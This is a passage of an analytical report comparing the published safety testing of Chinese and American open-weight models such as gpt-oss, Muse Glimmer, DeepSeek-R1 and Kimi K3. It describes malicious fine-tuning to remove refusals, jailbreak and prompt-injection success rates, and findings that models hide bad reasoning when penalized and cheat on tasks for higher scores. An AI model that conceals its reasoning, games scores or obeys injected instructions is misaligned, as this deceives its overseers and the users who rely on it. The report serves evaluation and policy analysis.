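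This approach to risk is sensible, but it settles few cases. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and give no numbers, so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The resilience test is also hard to apply to a model that people in every country can download on the same day. Judging by the least prepared country would be the cautious choice, but the framework has no rule on this.

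It is more specific about testing before release. It recommends that developers fine-tune their own model for harmful purposes and edit its weights, as an adversary would, to find the worst it can do. They should give auditors full access to the weights, check whether safeguards survive the many ways people modify models, and compare the results with what existing tools can do. If they later change the training method or give the model new tools, they should test the affected parts again.

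The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified copies, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. In August 2026, Z.ai gave the model to vetted security partners first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

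The framework could prove weak in practice because the testing it calls for depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of the best closed models, which are American. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing, including third-party audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Models that match them need standardised evaluations, and models well below them need only simplified ones. Chinese open-weight models generally trail the best closed models, so a Chinese developer could often claim one of the lighter categories. Its model would also need less testing each time an American company released a better closed one, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should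 change.

The framework's recommendations on publication are less demanding than those on testing. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. They do not specify that the evaluation data should include worst-case test results, or ask developers to publish the reasons for a release decision. They name peer review as an example of good practice and cite DeepSeek's R1, whose peer-reviewed safety report came out long after the weights.

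The only detailed request in the section on transparency is that model and system cards disclose whether the model reasons at length before it answers, whether any safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. These disclosures are useful mainly for hosted services.

Tse and colleagues also chose not to analyse how open release affects loss of control or systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these worse. They deliberately leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm.

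Three Z.ai employees contributed to the framework, but its requirements are recommendations to developers in general and do not commit Z.ai to following them. It is therefore not Z.ai's own safety framework. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of what Z.ai is willing to do, because the company accepted a delay, but it is only one release and Z.ai could handle the next one differently.

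### The rules Beijing is drafting

China may introduce binding rules on open model releases. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, and that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 has recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on rules for disclosing risks, tell users what security responsibilities come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. If the drafters adopt this advice, Chinese model cards could get noticeably longer. But developers can easily list prohibited uses without testing anything, so longer cards would not necessarily contain more information about what the models can do.

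Legal scholars have proposed stricter controls, none of which has become law. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Companies would file basic open-source technology with regulators, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to bar the release of any weights that someone could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Enforcing that rule would require dangerous-capability tests before release.

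Some people in the industry doubt that such rules are needed. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument about marginal risk is weaker because people can rent the chips they lack, as they can for Kimi K3.

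The most concrete proposal so far is a draft that the Ministry of Commerce published on 16 October 2026. It would require a licence to export the core technology of certain models, including their weights. The requirement would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models among the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, usage and safety, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A company could therefore need a licence because its model ranked in the top ten for safety.

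The draft would probably not end open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government plans streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The public can comment until 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form asks about the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy, so the information again goes to officials and not to users. ChinaTalk also says companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final. If they do, unpublished testing is likely to suffer.

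### Private diligence or real absence

The evidence that Chinese companies run tests they don't publish is strongest for content. They have to test how their public services handle forbidden subjects and show regulators the results, so a model card that omits these tests is little reason to think nobody ran them. For dangerous capabilities, the evidence is a report that DeepSeek ran some tests, the signatories' promise to assess models before release, and Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3. The reasons to think companies did not test for dangerous capabilities are that no Chinese rule requires it, the filing standard concentrates on other harms, and the most detailed guidance is voluntary. For biology and chemistry in particular, it seems at least as likely that companies ran no tests as that they ran them and kept the results private.

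Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how a model helped to plan a biological attack could help an attacker. But a developer could say which version it tested, when, for which dangers, and whether the result affected the release, without helping an attacker, and an outside auditor could confirm this. Regulators could publish a list of the tests they require for each model, which would show how much the filing system covers besides content.

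Decisions that put the company at a disadvantage would be more convincing evidence of testing than its statements. A developer that delays releasing its weights, withholds a version or removes dangerous material from the training data has probably found a problem, or at least looked for one. Results published later would help only if they included dates showing that the tests were run before the release.

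Outside tests of a model may not show whether its developer tested it. If an independent laboratory finds that a Chinese model helps with cyberattacks, the developer may have failed to test for this or, worse, may have known and released the model anyway. Telling these apart takes evidence from inside the company.

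## What have American developers published about the safety of their open models?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger of the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, then tested those copies. It published its findings the day it released the weights. Meta published less about Muse Glimmer, a smaller model released a year later. It tested the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, but inferred Glimmer's rating for cyberattacks and loss of control from a closed model.

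Two companies are a small sample of the American industry. Google, NVIDIA and xAI also publish weights, and their documentation may be either more or less extensive.

### How gpt-oss behaves as shipped

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has about twenty pages on safety. Some of them, like DeepSeek's report on R1, measure how the model behaves when nobody has altered it. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with as little as 16, such as a good laptop. Misusing either takes far less hardware than misusing Kimi K3.

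OpenAI removed some harmful material from the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, and later trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Both models did very well on its standard refusal test, but so do its other recent models, and OpenAI says the test is no longer very useful for measuring progress. It added a harder test built from longer conversations, similar to those people have with its products. On this test, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output between 69.2 and 96.7 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. The lowest figure was for requests to help with illegal but non-violent activity. OpenAI's closed models o4-mini and GPT-4o did worse on the same requests, at 65.8 and 57.3 per cent.

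OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-120b on harmful requests containing known jailbreaks. The model avoided unsafe output at least 97.9 per cent of the time in each of four subject areas. That figure isn't directly comparable with R1's apparently far worse result without its filter, because DeepSeek used different questions and jailbreaks. Known jailbreaks are also the easiest kind to train against. Within days of the release, a user claimed to have a new jailbreak that worked nearly every time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of early reactions.

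A business that builds a service on a language model usually gives it standing instructions, such as never to reveal a password, and expects the model to follow them even when a customer tries to persuade it not to. OpenAI tested this by having users try to make its models say "access granted" against their instructions, and its open models did worse than a closed one. The closed o4-mini resisted 91.7 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78.0 per cent and gpt-oss-20b 63.9 per cent. OpenAI says standing instructions may therefore be less effective at stopping jailbreaks in gpt-oss than in o4-mini, and suggests that developers fine-tune the models further to resist the attacks they encounter.

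The models also make things up. On a set of short factual questions, without access to the web, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 91 per cent. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini was wrong 75 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the larger open model.

OpenAI also explains why it put no direct training pressure on the reasoning that gpt-oss writes out before answering. It had found that a model penalized for bad thoughts in its reasoning can learn to hide them while still misbehaving. Without that pressure, developers can monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, but it may contain false or offensive material, so OpenAI advises them not to show it to customers unfiltered.

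### Testing the worst case

These results all describe the model before anyone has tampered with it. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss covered the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI had earlier told the US government's telecommunications agency that a rigorous assessment of open weights should do this.

In OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget. Such an attacker would first need to remove the model's refusals, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, and another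 in hacking. OpenAI has not released either copy.

OpenAI wanted to find out whether an attacker could push the model to "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for strong safeguards. No safeguard can be relied on once the weights are public, so a High rating would have been a strong reason not to publish them. OpenAI ran five biology tests and compared the models with human experts on four of them.

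| Test | What the model has to do | Human comparison | Result for the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Apparently able to assemble information on all five stages |
| Virology | Work out why laboratory experiments failed | Average human: 40% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that normally require hands-on experience or contacts in the field | Strong expert (80th percentile): 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | Above the strong expert, below the consensus |
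| Published protocols | Fix serious errors in common laboratory procedures | Median expert: 42%; experts' consensus: 54% | Below both |
| Unpublished protocols | Fix subtler errors in procedures that scientists had used themselves | Strong expert (80th percentile): 36.4% | Below |

The models did well on tests of knowledge and worse at finding the mistake in a procedure. OpenAI made the last test to measure how well models find such mistakes. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures from their own work, changed any that had been published, and set three questions on each, so a model could not have memorised the answers from the internet. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b was strong in biology but below High. It added that a model that reads only text is of limited use in a laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual.

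For hacking, OpenAI used more than a hundred public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The copy trained for hacking scored three percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on the professional challenges. OpenAI also built five simulated networks and asked the models to carry out a complete attack on each, but none succeeded, even with hints. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that neither copy had reached High. OpenAI acknowledges that these scores are probably lower bounds, because giving the model better tools could raise them.

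OpenAI's testing had two gaps. It did the malicious fine-tuning only on the larger model, although gpt-oss-20b is the one most people could run at home. This is reasonable if the smaller model is weaker in every dangerous field, which seems likely, but the tests did not check this directly. OpenAI also tested the third category in its framework, AI self-improvement, without malicious fine-tuning. It thought gpt-oss could plausibly reach High only in biology and hacking, and gpt-oss did no better than OpenAI's closed models on the software and research tasks in the tests.

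### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked three outsiders to criticise its method: the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates what advanced AI models can do. SecureBio also ran its own tests and found that the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 on biosecurity tasks but was less reliable than o3. These tests are stronger evidence than a review of the method because they did not rely on OpenAI's scores.

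The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. As a result, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created the test based on unpublished protocols. It also reported refusals separately from other failures. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge to answer it, so counting the two together can make a dangerous model appear to lack that knowledge.

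OpenAI lists the three urgent recommendations it declined and gives its reasons.

- Reviewers wanted it to give the model several attempts at every task and keep the best one. OpenAI had done some of this elsewhere and expected little more from repeating everything.
- They wanted it to drop the test based on published protocols, because it captures real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.
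- They wanted an estimate of how much an open model could help where closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions it used for testing, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

OpenAI's second refusal kept the published-protocols test in place. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests and failed only this one. A model's score on it therefore seemed especially important in deciding whether the model counted as High. OpenAI may be right that the test measures something the others miss. But its models had not passed the test, so the company had an interest in keeping it. The models also fell short on the new test of unpublished protocols, which reduces this concern.

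METR published its own account, which is less favorable than OpenAI's in places. Of METR's 17 recommendations, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight. The two are closer on the urgent recommendations, where METR counted five of six as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. One of the five was to add charts showing how biology and hacking scores rise when the model gets more attempts. OpenAI says in the card that it added these for both subjects, but METR found them for only one test.

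The terms of METR's review also limited what it could establish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft after OpenAI objected that drafts are confidential. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The material METR first received described malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, a closed model, because OpenAI had not yet run the final experiments on gpt-oss. This was a limitation, but it also let the reviewers influence those experiments.

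METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, or consider what would follow if a better-resourced organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and shared the new version. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, complain that OpenAI made its decision "without external oversight". That is fair if oversight means that someone outside the company can stop a release, but not if it means that no outsider had looked.

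### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI considered the release acceptable because, even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's High capability threshold and, in biology, did not substantially improve on open models already available. Mowshowitz thought this was the right rule, provided that OpenAI would have withheld the model if the results had been different. Wallace and colleagues say only that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

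The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the first reason. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for a High rating, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes the judgement holistically, considering test results, possible attackers and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set biology and chemistry thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. It does give 36.4 per cent as an indicative threshold on the unpublished-protocols test. Readers can see that the model fell short of that figure, but they can't work out what combination of scores would have made OpenAI hold the model back.

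A company that doesn't publish its thresholds can adjust them to suit a model it already wants to release. OpenAI may not have done this, and if it did set its thresholds in advance, publishing them would help its case. METR suggests a workable compromise, in which a company whose tests change shows the updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

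Reactions from people who follow AI safety were mostly favourable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful feedback and disclosing which advice it had rejected, though he did not always follow its reasoning. He also recalled that OpenAI had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models, failed to do it, and then quietly removed the promise. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher whose view Mowshowitz reports, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. He saw about a 25 per cent chance that people would later judge the model to have been High risk, but thought the release made the world safer on balance.

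A one-in-four chance of having misjudged the threshold is high for an irreversible decision. Greenblatt could make that estimate only because OpenAI had published so much. Nobody could have made a comparable estimate for R1 in January 2025 from DeepSeek's own documents.

Mowshowitz himself objected to a risk that OpenAI left out of the card. Developers elsewhere, including in China, could train their models on the outputs of gpt-oss, whose reasoning is fully visible, and learn how OpenAI trains its own. He considered this the main practical drawback of the release. It threatens American competitiveness as much as safety, and tests of biology or hacking would not detect it.

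OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for additional safety testing, according to Özcan and colleagues. The delay makes the documents more credible, because a company that only wanted to appear to test its models would have had little reason to postpone a launch it had already promised.

### Meta and Muse Glimmer

Meta announced Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and promised to publish the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, compressed it to less than 20 gigabytes, small enough for a powerful home computer, and designed it for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software.

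Meta introduced its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, as a more rigorous version of an earlier policy. The framework does not cover Glimmer. According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and so falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI". Meta says it assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

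The assessment rates Glimmer as "moderate or lower risk" in three areas. Meta tested Glimmer directly for chemistry and biology. It labels the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control as inferred, reasoning that Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings. Meta deserves credit for labelling the inference, because many readers would otherwise have assumed that it had run the tests.

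Meta's inference is plausible if the rating measured what Spark can do, because a small model distilled from a larger one is unlikely to be better at hacking. But the abstract of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents its conclusion as a judgement about Spark's deployment within Meta AI, the company's own product, and about "residual risks", the risks that remain after safeguards. Those safeguards do not cover downloaded copies of Glimmer, so a rating that depended on them would be weak evidence about the open model's risks.

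In chemistry and biology, Meta tested Glimmer on six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent on a virology test, for example, and 80.2 per cent on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols. Meta found that it performed roughly in line with two models of similar size, while Kimi K3, a much larger open model, did better on all six benchmarks. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". Meta says that separate tests, on the obstacles that would hold back a real attacker, supported the same rating, but the card doesn't include their scores.

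One of the similar-sized models was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which beat Glimmer on four of the six benchmarks, including virology, where it scored 43.5 per cent. Someone thinking of using Gemma can therefore learn something about its knowledge of dangerous biology from a competitor's model card. Google did not publish these results, so they add nothing to its own record. Developers can produce this kind of information with little effort, since the benchmarks already exist and Meta ran them on other companies' models.

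Meta does not describe any attempt to fine-tune Glimmer for harmful purposes, so its benchmarks don't show how capable the model could become if an attacker trained it further in a dangerous field. This omission is easier to defend than it would be for a stronger model. If the unmodified Glimmer knows less virology than Gemma, which anyone can already download and fine-tune, an attacker has little reason to choose Glimmer.

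The card is less informative about refusals. Meta says it evaluated whether Glimmer refuses harmful requests and gives sensible answers to borderline ones, but publishes no refusal rates. It also says some of its evaluations tested Glimmer together with input and output filters. Meta strongly recommends that people who download the weights add their own filters but, unlike DeepSeek, does not publish results both with and without filters.

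It does give figures for two problems that affect agents. On a test of how often a model passes on personal information inappropriately, Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4 per cent, compared with 12.1 for Gemma and 53.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The other test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Attacks succeeded against Glimmer 28.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than against Gemma and much less often than against Qwen.

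### The two American records

The seven questions give quite different results for OpenAI and Meta. The answers for Muse Glimmer come from its model card.

| Question | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety section? | Yes, about twenty pages | Yes, a few paragraphs and a table |
| Refusal tests? | Yes, extensive | Mentioned, but no refusal rates |
| Dangerous-capability tests? | Yes: biology, cyber and AI self-improvement | Chemistry and biology; cyber and loss of control inferred |
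| Tests of modified versions? | Yes, for biology and cyber, on the larger model | None described |
| Outside review? | Yes, of the method and of the model | None described |
| Explanation of the decision to release? | Yes, but without the full criteria for "High" | Yes, in brief |
| Public before the weights? | Yes, the same day | Apparently the same day, though Meta has edited the card since |

The last answer for Glimmer is tentative because the card's text has changed since some people downloaded the files in August. It now includes a note about a correction to those files.

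Meta's model card for Glimmer is less detailed in some respects than what Chinese companies have published. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3 could write working exploits, while Meta only inferred Glimmer's cyber capability. DeepSeek published several tables of figures on R1's refusals, and Meta published no such figures for Glimmer. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model card will contain. Model size explains some of the difference. Kimi K3 has more than ninety times as many parameters as Glimmer and is much more capable, so Moonshot had more to test. Meta also explained why it had done less.

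OpenAI produced the fullest safety record of the four, even though it judged its model to be below its own danger threshold. It did more safety work on that moderately capable model than Moonshot reported a year later for a considerably stronger one.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta's next release was Muse Spark Open, whose weights it published on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model from an American company. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta based it on version 1.2 of Muse Spark and kept a stronger family, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta could therefore hardly exempt the model from its framework on the grounds that it is weaker than Muse Spark.

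According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says the model passed release criteria derived from its scaling framework. Meta also says it gave the model extra safety training, which should help ordinary users but offers much less protection against an attacker who removes the refusals by fine-tuning.

Meta's statement about its criteria may be more important. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company's board was adopting a governance structure that would let the board define safety criteria for Meta's evaluations, according to SiliconANGLE. Criteria set by a board are harder for a product team to loosen under pressure to launch. But press accounts of Muse Spark Open report only that the model passed, not which dangers the criteria cover, how it scored, or whether Meta tested a maliciously fine-tuned copy.

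CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* recalls Zuckerberg's argument that advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies. That is a general reason to publish weights, and it would apply equally to a model that had failed its tests. To judge this release, a reader would need the test threshold and the model's score. METR asked OpenAI for its thresholds a year earlier and did not get them. Thresholds matter more for Muse Spark Open, which is almost certainly more capable than gpt-oss.

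## How big is the gap when both countries are measured the same way?

The table below applies the seven questions to four Chinese and four American models. The answers for Alibaba's Qwen3, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, Google's Gemma 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano come from a survey by Casper and colleagues, who looked only for certain safeguards. A question mark means the answer can't be determined from their survey.

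| Question | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen3 (China) | GLM-4.5 (China) | Kimi K3 (China) | gpt-oss (US) | Gemma 3 (US) | Nemotron-Nano (US) | Muse Glimmer (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety section? | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal tests? | Yes | ? | ? | None described | Yes | ? | ? | No figures |
| Dangerous-capability tests? | No | ? | ? | Cyber | Yes | ? | ? | Chemistry, biology |
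| Tests of modified versions? | No | No | No | None described | Yes | No | No | None described |
| Outside review? | Yes | ? | ? | In part | Yes | ? | ? | None described |
| Release decision explained? | No | ? | ? | Benefits only | Yes | ? | ? | Briefly |
| Public before the weights? | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Apparently |

OpenAI accounts for most of the American lead. gpt-oss gets a yes on all seven questions. Muse Glimmer gets four, if its tentative yes on timing counts. R1 gets three, and K3 gets three plus a partial yes.

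A yes in the first row can mean very little. For R1 it means eleven pages, but for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 it means one to three sentences about choosing safer training data. Google and Alibaba may have written more on subjects outside the survey.

Only gpt-oss has a yes in the row on modified versions, which is also the only row without a question mark. As far as the record shows, the developers of the other seven models published no test of what their model could do if an attacker retrained it.

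### A standard that almost nobody meets

A larger review found that thorough testing is also rare beyond these eight models. Paskov and colleagues, writing for RAND, an American research organisation, examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. A family is a set of related models, such as the two sizes of gpt-oss. They judged each family against four criteria for "proportional evaluation", meaning tests that account for the particular risks of downloadable weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

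These counts combine all the developers, so they can't show directly which country does better, but they limit how large the gap can be. At most one American family met the whole standard. American developers could still lead among the families that met one, two or three criteria, but no more than 18 of the 37 families met any of the criteria.

The family that passed is probably gpt-oss. Casper, who also worked on the RAND review, wrote in a paper with other colleagues that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. Reviewers of the risks particular to open weights would very likely check for that. Another developer could have done the same in the months between the two studies. But if gpt-oss is the family that passed, no Chinese family in the sample met the standard, and neither did any from Google, Meta, Microsoft or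 NVIDIA.

### Five safeguards in ten popular models

Casper and colleagues' survey is small enough to split by country. They used Hugging Face's download figures from 15 October 2025 to find the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released a general-purpose text model that year. They then took each organisation's most downloaded model and searched its technical report and model card for five safeguards:

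- choosing training data so that the model does not learn dangerous or abusive material;
- training the model to resist people who try to remove its safeguards;
- testing deliberately modified copies;
- releasing the model in stages;
- building in ways to trace the model later, such as a watermark hidden in the weights.

They chose these safeguards because each could still make a difference to a model that anyone can download and alter. For each one, they recorded how much the developer had written, from nothing to a dedicated section or paper. None of the ten developers wrote about resisting removal, staged release or tracing, which leaves two safeguards to compare.

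| Model | Developer | Country | Safer training data | Tests of modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | US | Section | Nothing |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | US | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | US | Paragraph | Nothing |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | Paragraph | Nothing |
| Gemma 3 | Google | US | 1–3 sentences | Nothing |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 1–3 sentences | Nothing |
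| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | Nothing | Nothing |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | Nothing | Nothing |
| LLaDA-8B | Researchers at Renmin University | China | Nothing | Nothing |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG | South Korea | Nothing | Nothing |

All five American developers wrote something about safer training data, but only one of the four Chinese developers did. If nationality made no difference and the three developers that wrote nothing were spread at random among the nine, the chance that all three were Chinese would be about 1 in 21. This is only a rough guide, because the companies were picked for their popularity rather than at random, but the difference looks like more than luck. Unlike the lead in the seven questions, it doesn't depend on OpenAI. Without gpt-oss, all four remaining American developers still wrote something, compared with one of the four Chinese developers.

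It is harder to say how much this lead matters. Casper and colleagues note that some of the American passages describe safety training done late in a model's development, which an attacker can undo fairly easily. Model cards also often omit how much data the developer removed, so outsiders can't judge how serious the effort was. Even a well-documented effort can fail, and Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one form of data filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss.

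The empty entries are also weak evidence of neglect, and Casper and colleagues say their table is not a scorecard. A developer may not have used a safeguard, may have used it without saying so, or may have had no method that works. The last explanation is especially plausible for training a model to resist tampering, since even the best techniques fail against a determined attacker.

The survey's choice of safeguards also leaves out a good deal of published work. R1 has nothing in any of the five categories because DeepSeek's safety report is about refusals and a filter that anyone running the model can leave out. For the same reason, the survey doesn't count separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A hospital that wants to run Qwen3 safely could still make good use of Qwen3Guard, so it would be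 wrong to conclude from the table that Alibaba had offered it only a sentence or two.

Casper and colleagues also examined six image and video generators, most of which appear in earlier research on deepfakes. Alibaba, for its Wan models, and the German company Black Forest Labs, for FLUX, each wrote one to three sentences about choosing safer training data. Tencent, Britain's Stability AI and Israel's Lightricks wrote nothing about any of the five safeguards. No American company made any of the six generators, so this comparison can't show whether American developers document safety better, but the Chinese developers did no worse than the others.

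### Counting words on 500 cards

Chae and colleagues looked at many more models in much less depth. They searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for words related to twelve kinds of risk, using a list based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. They report that 376 of the 500 (75.2 per cent) had safety-specific fields. Words about information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and words about bias in 183.

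The developer breakdown sorts model cards by how many of these words they contain. Meta's and Google's cards contain more than most, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models are mostly at the low end. Cards for DeepSeek's models and for gpt-oss range from sparse to extensive. OpenAI released only two sizes of gpt-oss, so its spread probably comes from copies that other people converted or retrained and uploaded with their own cards.

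The American lead appears here again, but it may not reflect a difference between the countries. Qwen models make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, or 96 models, so a Chinese average would mostly measure how Alibaba documents its models. The American figures have a similar problem. Meta's total includes its OPT models from 2022, so some of its cards reflect how Meta documented models before ChatGPT existed.

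The word list is also loose. Any form of "capability", "chemistry" or "biology" counts towards chemical, biological and nuclear risk, and "capabilities" also counts towards information security. A card that advertises a model's "strong capabilities in chemistry" would count under both headings even if it mentioned no risks. "Environment" counts towards environmental harm, though cards for coding models often use the word for the software a program runs in. The count can detect a card with almost no text, but it can't distinguish a safety test from promotional text. The 75.2 per cent figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of these cards that contain any safety information.

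Chae and colleagues also counted usage policies, which list what people may not do with a model. Only 106 models, or 21.2 per cent, came with one. The researchers left out Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because Qwen's model cards and licences don't refer to it. Crediting it to all 96 Qwen models would have raised the total to 202. Leaving it out was reasonable, since someone who downloads Qwen may never learn that the policy exists, but the count therefore doesn't distinguish models whose policy isn't linked from models that have none.

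American and Chinese companies both have usage policies that may be hard to enforce. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that gives people broad rights to use and change the software. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the same licence, together with a usage policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for restrictions on use, so a court might not enforce either company's policy. DeepSeek, by contrast, wrote restrictions into its own licence for some models, including one on military use. In principle, that gives it a stronger legal claim against misuse, although it would still struggle to find out who had misused a downloaded model.

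Both surveys rely on download counts, which favour small models. Qwen3 comes in a version with 0.6 billion parameters that will run on almost any laptop, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Many of the most downloaded models are therefore too weak to need a biological-weapons test, and a model card with little detail may be adequate for them. A ranking by downloads can also miss a model like K3, whose documentation matters much more. Counting only the strongest release from each company would give a better picture of the risk, but the sample would be smaller.

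Better documentation also doesn't mean better behaviour. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an American safety start-up, in which open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating on tasks to get a higher score. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models was also the most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in what it read, and these attacks succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time. NVIDIA had written more about safer training data than Z.ai had, but its models shared some of the same faults.

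### Is it the country or the company?

The surveys suggest that American developers publish somewhat more safety documentation, but the American developers surveyed also tend to be larger and richer, and some keep their best models private. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

Being large probably makes it easier for a company to produce thorough safety documentation, but plenty of large companies don't. Testing is expensive, and a start-up racing to release a model has few people to spare for it. In Casper and colleagues' table, the three Chinese developers that wrote nothing about safety are two young companies and a university group, while the American developers are all large or very well funded. But big companies differ a great deal. Alibaba wrote about as much as Google, IBM wrote more than either, and LG wrote nothing. Smaller companies also sometimes do better than larger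 ones. DeepSeek published detailed refusal figures for R1, while Meta, which is far bigger, published none for Glimmer. A popular model from a small American developer would be the best test of whether size matters, but there isn't one in the top ten.

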